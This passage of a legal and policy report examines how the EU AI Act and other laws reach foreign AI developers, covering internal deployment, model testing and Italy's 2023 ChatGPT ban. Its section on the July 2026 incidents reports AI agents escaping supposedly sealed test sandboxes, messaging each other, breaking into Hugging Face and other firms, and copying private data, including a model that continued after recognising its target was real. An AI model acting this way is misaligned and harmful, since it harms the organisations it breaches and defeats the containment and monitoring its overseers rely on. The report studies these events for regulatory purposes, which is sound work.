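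The threshold also rises with the size of the original model. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, another company could use 9 × 10^25 to modify it, more than four times the outside estimate for training GPT-4, and still not become the provider. Computation is easy to count, but it's a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach the threshold. A lower one would have given thousands of small firms a model developer's paperwork, often for harmless changes such as teaching a model legal vocabulary.

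### When a local change is enough

A country can easily justify a rule on the answers its residents receive if the legislature wrote the rule with chatbots in mind, which Britain's had not. Officials can check the answers themselves, but they have to keep checking because a developer can alter a filter overnight. Compliance also costs little, as it did for the hypothetical developer's filter, so a sanction can easily persuade a developer to comply. But the developer can leave the version it sells elsewhere unchanged.

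A local version protects people less well when harm crosses borders. British filters stop a user in Manchester from making a sexualised picture of a neighbour, but a user in Ohio could make the same picture and post it where the neighbour's friends would see it. This may be one reason X applied its editing block to all users, since Grok's account posts its pictures on a network read worldwide. The separate app sends each picture only to the person who asked for it, and the reporters were still getting sexualised images from the chatbot two weeks after X announced its limits.

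## Internal deployment: whether the AI Act covers a model that is never sold

Because anyone can open a Grok account, Reuters reporters could test the model and show that it still did not behave as promised. Nobody outside a company can run that kind of test on a model that only its staff use. Developers often keep a model to themselves for months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for half a year, and they may never release some models. A foreign regulator's power normally begins with a sale, so lawyers have had to ask whether the AI Act covers a model that has not yet been sold, or one that never will be.

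An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

### What companies do with unreleased models

Staff use these models for programming, legal work and ordinary office tasks, but researchers worry most about their use in AI research. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built on Gemini models, has made Google's data centres, its chip designs and the training of Gemini more efficient. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. When a company uses its models to build later ones, its internal choices affect what it can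 sell years afterwards.

A model can also be riskier inside the company than outside it. Customers usually get a version that refuses harmful requests, while staff often work with a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. The company may let this version read all its code, start training runs and direct other models. An employee with the right permissions could change the model's instructions, by mistake or on purpose.

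Once a developer releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals examine it, whether or not the developer cooperates. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model produces none of these signals. A market regulator learns about it from the company, from a leak or after an accident.

### Four ways the Act might apply

The most detailed legal analysis is *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* by Pistillo (2025), who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He starts from Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, and finds four ways it might cover internal use. These depend on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which is a model together with the parts that make it usable, such as an interface or access to tools.

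Putting into service is the most straightforward of the four. Article 2(1)(a) covers a provider that puts an AI system into service in the Union, and Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The Act doesn't define supply, but Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that it means making available. On that reading, a developer from any country would put a system into service by giving its European staff access to it. It is unclear whether giving access to an employee in Dublin is enough if the servers are in Oregon. But the Commission treats API access as placing a model on the Union market, and an employee's login is hard to distinguish from a customer's in this respect.

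Pistillo also considers a wide reading of "placing on the market". The Act's definition requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity", but not a payment. In the EU's deforestation regulation, the same phrase covers use in a company's own business. If the AI Act worked the same way, a developer could place a model on the market without having any customers. Pistillo doubts this reading because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

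The company may also come within the Act through its staff in the EU. Article 2(1)(b) covers "deployers", meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, if they are in the Union. A foreign company's Dublin office fits this description when it uses an in-house coding agent, wherever the company built the agent.

Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". In Pistillo's example, a foreign company's system does AI research abroad, and the company shares the results with its staff in Europe, who use them. Recital 22 refers to output that is "intended to be used in the Union", so a result that reaches Europe by accident may not count.

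The provisions on putting into service, staff in the EU and output used there all apply to AI systems, and the Act imposes few duties on a system that it neither bans nor classes as high-risk. An agent that runs experiments is normally neither banned nor high-risk. A tool that ranks job applicants for the Dublin office would be high-risk, but the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. The duties that matter for a frontier developer are to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These apply to general-purpose models, so Pistillo has to show that coverage of a system extends to the model inside it.

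### From the system to the model

The best argument against applying the Act to a model used only internally is the wording of Article 2(1)(a). It mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market, and Recital 97 confirms that the duties on models should apply once the developer has placed them on the market. A developer that has only used its model internally can therefore argue that those duties don't yet apply.

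Pistillo's main reply relies on the same recital, which says that a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Companies rarely get much use from a bare model. To run experiments, it needs access to code, computing power and other tools, which make it part of an AI system. On this argument, a developer that gives its European staff such a system has also placed the model on the market, and all the duties on models apply.

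He adds that it would be perverse for the Act to cover internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, because it would then apply to a company's weaker, specialised models and exempt its most capable ones. He concedes that this might fit the Act's design, since its duties on models are in some ways a lighter version of those on systems.

The main reply's weak point is that it depends on a recital, as does the Commission's claim that the copyright duty covers training abroad. Pistillo accepts that a recital can't override an article. He rejects a reading of Recital 109 that would exempt anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research, because it would depart from the article. A developer could likewise argue that Recital 97 can't add internal use to an article that leaves it out. The Commission would probably say that the recital only clarifies "placing on the market",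 a term the Act defines loosely. The Commission's position seems slightly stronger, but no court has considered the question.

The argument that covering a system also covers its model also requires the developer to put the system into service, which the Act defines by reference to use in the Union. Researchers in Dublin who receive results from a system in California are not using that system. The provision on output may therefore trigger the light duties on systems without the heavier duties on models.

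### Scientific research and product development

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company has "specifically developed" and put to use for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A frontier developer might claim that this exemption covers an AI that does AI research.

Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly because of the words "specifically" and "sole". The company must have built the model for science and must use it for nothing else. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once the developer has put the system to use. (The separate exemption for work before deployment, in Article 2(8), ends at the same moment on his reading.)

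The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product and process orientated research means work to develop a product or further develop a substance, and it can include trials in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. The distinction therefore depends on the scale and purpose of the work.

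Some AI research is easy to classify this way. Safety researchers sometimes train a model with a deliberate flaw, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, to see whether later training removes it. This work is small-scale, controlled and not meant for sale, so it would count as science. A system that finds better training methods, or uses the company's chips more efficiently, would count as product-oriented because the company will use the results in its next model.

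The analogy is less helpful for larger projects. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research, so a project's size can't determine whether it counts as research. The preamble to the EU's data-protection law also describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A project's purpose is hard to identify too, since a new learning method may begin as basic research and end up in every later product. REACH also exempts substances used in product research from registration for five years if the company notifies the EU's chemicals agency. The AI Act has no similar temporary exemption, so a company's research is either covered by the Act or outside it.

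Even so, this is the firmest part of Pistillo's case, because it relies on the text of an article of the Act. A company that uses its best model for research, programming and customer support can hardly claim that research is the model's sole purpose. It could train a separate version for research alone, but the Commission counts all versions from one pretraining run as a single model. If the company sells any of them, it would struggle to show that it had developed the model specifically for science.

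Article 2(3) also excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation uses them. An American developer that runs a system only for the Pentagon is outside the Act for that system, but it loses the exclusion if it also uses the system for commercial research. The article refers to systems and not to general-purpose models, so a developer that sells a model in Europe probably still has duties for that model even if an army uses a version of it.

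### Recital 97 and the Commission's reading

Under Recital 97, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence seems to withdraw this exemption from the most powerful models, those with systemic risk, which "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the harm they could do.

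One reading is that a small company's in-house model is exempt but a frontier model never is. The order of the sentences supports this. A developer would reply that the "relevant" obligations are only those that already apply under the articles, and that these begin when a model is placed on the market. But that would give the second sentence no effect, a result courts usually avoid.

Even on the more generous reading, withdrawing an exemption doesn't create a connection with the Union. If nobody there uses or buys a model, and nothing it produces goes there, Article 2(1) doesn't cover it, however dangerous it is.

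The European Commission took a middle position in its 2025 guidelines. Its examples of placing on the market include a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is "essential for providing a product or service" to others or affects people's rights in the Union. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this test. Pistillo cites the example to support the wide reading of "placing on the market", but he leaves out the two conditions. A frontier model that only does research might meet neither of them, and the example doesn't treat models with systemic risk differently. The guidelines also repeat the rule that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has put it into service as part of a system, so the Commission could rely on either the example or this rule.

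Much would depend on the meaning of "essential". A model that detects abuse of a European chatbot, or keeps its servers running, could well be essential to the service. The condition about rights could cover a model that analyses customers' data. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk as saying that Grok would read every post and watch every video on X to choose what users see, an internal process that would clearly affect people in Europe.

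This is harder to say of a model that helps design next year's product, because nobody is receiving that product yet. The company could also argue that its engineers would have managed without the model, only more slowly, but that argument will become less believable as AI does more of the work.

Andrš concludes that companies can't assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. This is more cautious than Pistillo's conclusion and easier to accept, since it requires only that the Commission has a serious argument for covering such models. The EU did not settle the question in its July amendment. None of the main changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) concerns internal use.

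### Three invented developers

Suppose a San Francisco company has 60 researchers in Dublin who log in to an unreleased frontier model, which writes code and runs experiments on servers in Oregon. The company has probably put an AI system into service for its own use in the Union, and the scientific research exemption doesn't apply because the experiments are meant to improve its products. Recital 97 treats a provider's model as placed on the market once the provider puts its own system containing that model into service. If a court accepts this, the company must assess the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents, even though it has never sold the model.

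However, the company can escape most of this by cancelling the Dublin researchers' 60 logins to the new model. The researchers would go back to the version that customers use, or move to California. The loss would be small for a company of that size, and work on the new model would continue. A strict reading of the Act would then have reduced Europe's access to advanced research without making the research any safer. The Commission would also lose potential witnesses in Dublin, where Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

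Suppose that another company sells last year's model in the EU and keeps its new one for staff in California. Nobody in Europe uses the new model, so the Commission can't rely on the provisions on putting into service and on European staff. It would have to argue that the new model is essential to the service that Europeans buy. That argument could succeed if the new model maintains the software behind the service, but probably not if it only does research.

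If the company developed the new model from the same pretraining run as the old one, the Commission would regard the two as a single model that is already on the market. If the new model comes from a separate run but the company later sells it in Europe, the lifecycle duties apply retroactively to the months of internal use.

Officials may also learn from the company's paperwork for the old model that a newer, stronger one exists, though they would learn little about what it can do. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice must report on each top-tier model they sell, and the report must outline how they plan to develop that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

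Finally, a company with no customers, staff or offices in the EU might use its own frontier model in Texas to design medicines. If it then sells a design to a firm in Munich, someone in the EU is using the model's output, and Article 2(1)(c) may apply. The company would then have the few duties that apply to an ordinary AI system. It would probably not have the duties that apply to the model itself, because it has not put the system into service in the EU.

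The Act doesn't apply to a company that sells nothing to Europeans, even if that company runs the most capable model in the world. It is as far out of European regulators' reach as Clearview, and has a better legal defence because Clearview collected Europeans' photographs.

### What officials can find out

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with laws in California and New York and a bill in the US Congress. They found three gaps in how these rules deal with internal use, which they call scope ambiguity, static compliance criteria and information asymmetry. On the scope of the AI Act, they largely follow the same reasoning as Pistillo, including the reliance on Recital 97, so their agreement adds little independent support. The gap in the federal bill is plainer. It defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access, so its ban on deploying a noncompliant model would never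 affect a model that stays inside the company.

"Static criteria" here means rules that suit a product with fixed versions. A company that sells a model has to keep it fairly stable for its customers, but it can change an internal model every day. Staff may fine-tune it on the company's code, connect it to new tools or make several variants for different jobs. If a company assesses a model in January and alters it daily through February, the model could be much more capable by March, even if no single change seemed important.

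The Code of Practice deals with this better than a yearly review would, because signatories must reassess a model when its abilities or its access to tools change materially. But the signatory decides which changes are material, and officials have no independent record of the changes.

The information gap is the most serious of the three for a foreign regulator. Kwon and Casper note that signatories owe the Commission a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, the main document is the company's safety framework, which describes in general terms how it handles risk. Signatories must report serious incidents at any stage, so officials may first learn that a model exists when they hear about an accident. But Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future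 incidents may not be.

To establish that the law applies, a regulator needs to know how large a model is and what the company does with it, but it can demand this information only if the law applies. The Commission can now evaluate models before their release (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but it first has to know which model to ask for.

This problem is smaller when a foreign developer also sells a model in Europe. The developer must normally appoint a representative there, and officials can ask that person what else it is running. The developer may refuse to answer about a model it considers outside the Act, but officials would learn something from the refusal. The company in Texas has no representative and no reason to reply to officials' questions.

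### What a fine could achieve

The hypothetical developer from the start of the report refused to delay using a new model in its own research because the delay would have cost $10 billion, far more than the maximum fine and a year's exclusion from the market combined.

The threat is weaker still if the model is purely internal. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn has no effect when nobody outside the company has the model, and it doesn't extend to the developer's other models. The remaining penalty is a fine of at most $1.5 billion, or 15% of what the delay would cost. Before paying, the developer could spend years in court arguing that the Act doesn't apply.

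A demand for information is different. Suppose the Commission wants a report every three months on what the internal model can do, what staff use it for and what has gone wrong, and that preparing these reports costs $5 million a year. Complying is then cheaper than the expected fine if the chance of the full fine is above one in 300, so a developer might comply even if it thought it would probably win in court.

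Besides the expense of preparing the reports, the developer would face the risk that a description of an unreleased model leaks to rivals, who would find it valuable. Accepting the duty would also weaken the developer's argument that the Act doesn't cover internal use, and the Commission's next demand might be more expensive to meet. A likely compromise is for the developer to give officials some information voluntarily while denying that it has to.

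### California and New York

The home states of frontier developers have avoided most of the argument about scope by naming internal use in their laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two laws have similar provisions, and their main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

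Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party and deal with internal use separately. A large developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review its assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

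Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require a report within 24 hours. California also protects employees who work on these risks and report them, while New York has no equivalent protection. Unlike California, New York requires developers to register with the state and renew the registration every two years.

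Kwon and Casper criticise both laws for not defining "extensively". A company could describe months of daily use by hundreds of engineers as continued development. The states also receive only summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither can check their accuracy. New York's law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so its reach still depends on where the work happens.

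The state penalties are small. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, 1/1,500 of the maximum EU fine on the hypothetical developer. But California requires little more than documents, which are cheap to produce, and it doesn't have to show that anyone bought the model. Its attorney general can sue in California courts, and the company has its offices and bank accounts in the state. These laws don't let either state order a company to stop using a model internally, so they do no more than EU law to prevent a dangerous experiment.

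Foreign regulators benefit only partly from these laws. Officials in Brussels can read the frameworks on the companies' websites and compare them with what the companies tell the Commission. The quarterly summaries are confidential. California may pass the reports it receives to its legislature and governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign authorities.

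## Testing: the AI agent escapes of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, running programs and using websites. Both companies sell models in the European Union, but OpenAI never meant to sell the model that did most of the damage in its case. The European Commission therefore has to work out whether the AI Act lets it respond to an accident in an American laboratory.

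### How the agents got out

Developers test how good their models are at attacking computer systems to learn which safeguards each one needs. For one such test, OpenAI gave its models hacking puzzles on virtual computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. It left out the safeguards that protect customers' versions. Of the 898 puzzles, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents that got stuck on these looked for the answers elsewhere.

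OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the order of events. During training in late May, agents reached the internet through a flaw in a service for installing software. They also used the service to leave messages for one another. An internal team noticed, but the managers who later had to respond did not know how far the activity had gone. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI rebuilt the service after it crashed in early July, but the agents were online again within days.

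From 10 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. They took control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's internal research model drove the intrusion. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, repeated one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part two days later. It has since deactivated the research model, which only a few staff had used, according to CyberScoop.

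The news led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. The models mostly took the real companies for part of the exercise. In the most serious case, the invented target shared its name with a real company, and Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of that company's data.

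The incidents involved three models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and continued, while the research model stopped. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test.

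### From talks to the brink of proceedings

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had briefed them before going public and that a more formal follow-up was possible, according to *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, a Reuters story in Asharq Al-Awsat. The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later. A regulation on how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine took effect on 10 August (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

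The EU's tone hardened in September. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reported another incident that had stayed secret for weeks, and members of the European Parliament called on the AI Office to use its new powers instead of letting companies report on themselves. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

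OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Euronews article at length.

On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The panel had convened specially to discuss losses of control. In Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Some of the security questions concerned whether models run in environments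 that they cannot break out of (Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*). She also maintained that the Act was adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission still wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission's spokesperson had said only that officials were assessing the two companies' replies. Opening proceedings would not be a finding that either company had broken the law.

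### Article 2(8)

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of an AI system or model from the Act until the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service.

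He is right about the escape, because putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose. OpenAI did not supply the research model's agents to anyone in Europe, and nobody intended them to break into Hugging Face.

The exception in Article 2(8) for "testing in real world conditions" doesn't apply here, even though the agents escaped into the real world. The Act defines such testing as checking a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to show that it complies with the Act, but OpenAI thought it was running a sealed test in its own laboratory.

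Scannell's broader statement goes too far. The exemption covers a model only until it reaches the market. The research model never did, so its exemption never ended. But OpenAI (2026), in its first statement, contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with a "pre-release" model, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. If Europeans could buy it in July, the exemption no longer covered tests on it. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. OpenAI might reply that it was testing a version without the usual safeguards, which nobody could buy, but the Commission counts all versions from one pretraining run as a single model. For Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the exemption covered only tests run before each model's release.

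Article 55 of the Act requires developers to test top-tier models, so it would also be odd if the Act had no bearing on how they run those tests.

### The effects theory

An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different account. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates globally and that the incident affected customers in the EU.

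The text gives this theory little support. Article 2(1) does not list harm to people in the Union among its connections. The nearest one it lists is the use of a system's output in the Union, which does not cover models and probably does not cover accidents. An escape also does not end the exemption in Article 2(8), which ends when the developer sells the model or puts it into service.

The Commission could still appeal to the Act's purpose. The Court of Justice often reads EU laws in light of their aims, and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights is one of the aims in Article 1. A company that kept a model off the market because it was too dangerous would escape the Act even if the model did serious damage in Europe. But judges are usually reluctant to fill such a gap when a fine depends on the answer, because companies are entitled to know in advance what the law prohibits.

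The comparison with a virus may support the critics' case more than the Commission's. The EU regulates laboratories that handle genetically modified microbes under a separate directive on containment. Lawmakers could write a similar directive for AI tests, but it would reach only laboratories in Europe.

The effects theory resembles the qualified effects test in *Intel*, which requires effects in the Union to be foreseeable, immediate and substantial. OpenAI would have some trouble arguing that the effect was unforeseeable, since some of its staff had known from late May that agents could get online. The effect was immediate, because the agents acted directly on Hugging Face's servers. It is doubtful that the effect was substantial, because the agents took a limited amount of private data. The Court could add up Intel's small deals only because they formed part of one strategy, and a laboratory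 accident involves no such strategy.

The test is harder to meet for Anthropic because it believed its models had no internet connection, and by October the Commission did not know whether any of the three victims was in the EU. The German wiki may be a clearer example of an effect in Europe than either.

Even if the incidents met this test, the Commission would still need a provision of the Act that covers them.

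### A failure by a company that already sells in Europe

According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This legal ground is narrower and much safer, because both companies sell top-tier models in Europe and so already have duties on systemic risk under Article 55.

The Next Web notes that these duties attach to a model only once it is on the market, and the research model never was. The Commission could avoid this problem by focusing on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that took part in the break-in. OpenAI tested it in the same flawed environment as the research model. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A developer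 that tests a commercial model under those conditions has arguably failed to manage that model's risks, regardless of what else it tests there.

OpenAI would probably reply that the Act defines a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the Union market or society, and that the theft of some test answers falls far short of that. But the duty concerns risks, so the Commission can rely on what might have happened. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

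Incident reporting offers a second narrow but weaker ground. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI connected its model to the breach on 20 July and briefed the Commission before announcing it the next day. It was late only if the five days ran from the June alert, when no outside organisation had yet been broken into. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and published them on 30 July, so its compliance may depend on which day it told the Commission.

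A fine would also be harder to impose because the incidents happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, even though the duties already applied. The companies would argue that EU law does not allow a penalty for conduct before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if it showed that a failure continued into August, for instance because a company had not updated its risk assessment.

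### What each reading would let the Commission demand

In Scannell's interpretation, the Commission could ask about models already on sale but could not compel a company to answer questions about the research model. A company might answer anyway to stay on good terms with the Commission.

The anonymous official's reading would let the Commission examine everything about the research model, including its training records, its test logs and the warnings that staff had missed. It would add less to the Commission's power over the model itself, because OpenAI has already deactivated it and there is no copy on the European market to recall.

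On the narrower ground, officials could ask how a developer contains and monitors tests on the models it sells. An honest answer would also describe much of the equipment that the research model used. The Commission could then ask for better containment and threaten to restrict products that Europeans pay for. The subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin fit this ground well, since a regulator can ask about security and outside evaluation without first proving that the Act covers unsold models.

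American officials have a simpler task because they have authority over the companies themselves and American courts can enforce their demands. They don't have to show that anyone could buy the model, although they do need some other legal wrong, such as a deceptive statement to customers. In the autumn, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October, the day of Virkkunen's speech, it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on their safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Axios reporting. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states had already told it to preserve its records.

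### How Brussels found out

The Commission discovered none of these incidents itself. Hugging Face detected the first one, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. Anthropic discovered its own incidents through a search three months after the earliest one, and without that search the Commission would probably never have heard of them.

The Commission may not have passed the companies' briefings to the European Parliament, which might explain why Benifei, a member of the Parliament, complained that the news came from a company blog post. In both the briefings and the blog post, the information came from the developer. According to Euronews, the Scientific Panel's experts warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported.

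Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission can also interview developers' staff during investigations and has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The OpenAI team that saw agents online in May could have used such a channel, but its members would have had to recognise that the event mattered to the Commission, and even OpenAI's managers had not grasped its importance.

A heavy penalty could make this dependence worse. Suppose the hypothetical developer finds an old break-in that nobody else has noticed. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that someone else will expose the break-in, its expected fine for staying silent is at most $150 million. If it expects a larger fine for confessing, staying silent is cheaper, and not searching at all may look cheaper still. Competition authorities face the same problem with secret cartels and reduce or waive the fines of members that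 come forward. The Commission could do the same for developers that disclose voluntarily and keep its largest fines for concealment.

### Whether a penalty would change how companies test

Better containment costs little compared with a fine, so a developer that believed the Commission could prove its case would have a strong reason to comply. The change would also spread beyond Europe, because a company has no reason to build a secure test environment for the European version of a model and an insecure one for everyone else.

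The effect of European pressure so far is hard to judge because the companies acted before the Commission did. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of a problem. By late August OpenAI had delayed its most advanced training runs, put the largest planned one on hold and begun monitoring the reasoning of its more capable models in training and in tests that use tools. It described the setback to its research as significant. The hypothetical developer refused such a delay when a foreign regulator demanded it, but a company may accept one when it fears its own models, or lawsuits and investigations at home.

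The effects theory could also discourage some useful tests. Developers must still test the top-tier models they sell, so they can't avoid the risk of an escape by testing those less. No such duty clearly covers a research model that stays in the laboratory. If an escape brought such a model under the Act, a developer could reduce its own legal risk by building a safer test environment, but it could also skip the hacking tests and use the model without knowing what it can do.

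## API release: Italy's orders, withheld models and the AI Office's powers

A developer that sells a model through an API runs it on servers it controls and can usually tell which country a request came from. It can therefore refuse users in Milan, give them an older model or remove one feature without changing the service elsewhere. Officials can order the developer to switch the model off in their country, or block the site themselves, as Indonesia did with Grok, whereas stopping a shipment of beef requires them to watch the ports.

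### ChatGPT's four weeks out of Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT briefly let some users see other people's conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT can't answer users there without processing their data, so the ban effectively closed the service in Italy. OpenAI had 20 days to respond or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, and the company itself withdrew ChatGPT from Italy.

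Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models and did not adequately protect children under 13. But the conditions for ChatGPT's return, in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), mostly concerned what OpenAI told people and let them refuse. The company had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and correct or delete false statements about them. It had to ask Italian users to declare that they were over 18. It also had to base training on users' data on consent or "legitimate interest", which EU law sometimes accepts in place of consent, instead of on its contract with them.

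ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline. Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* that OpenAI had added information about its training data, a form for EU users to object to training on their data, and an age check at sign-up. The age check was apparently a button that users pressed to confirm their age.

OpenAI made some changes only for Italy, such as a page greeting returning Italian users. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that the objection form went to all European users. Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI had also given users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of training. The Italian order may have hastened this, but OpenAI was preparing a business version whose customers would have wanted the setting anyway.

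The order affected training slightly, because OpenAI would have fewer conversations to train later models on. OpenAI did not have to retrain its existing models or remove Italians' data from them, although the Garante had questioned whether that training was legal.

The changes were cheap, and OpenAI had more at stake than the Italian market. Authorities in France, Spain, Poland and several German states opened investigations, and Europe's data-protection regulators set up a joint task force in April. The hypothetical developer that earns $4 billion a year from a foreign market would lose about $11 million for each day of exclusion, so it would recover $30 million spent on notices and forms within three days.

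### Who felt the block

A block on an API also puts pressure on the regulator, because its own residents lose the service. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of an Italian releasing new software on a given day, normally 2.4%, fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Three broader measures of their activity showed no clear change, and neither did the work of programmers without an affiliation, so the study is weak evidence that the ban halved anyone's output.

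They also found more searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and more use of the anonymity software Tor. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports a similar rise in VPN searches, but its figures cover all internet users in Italy and don't show how many people reached ChatGPT that way. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant also powered by OpenAI, kept working throughout, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). The order had closed ChatGPT, but companies could still sell Italians other products built on the same technology.

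### The fine that a court annulled

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not reported the leak, had started training without identifying a legal basis, had told people too little and had no system for verifying users' ages. OpenAI had also failed to run a campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

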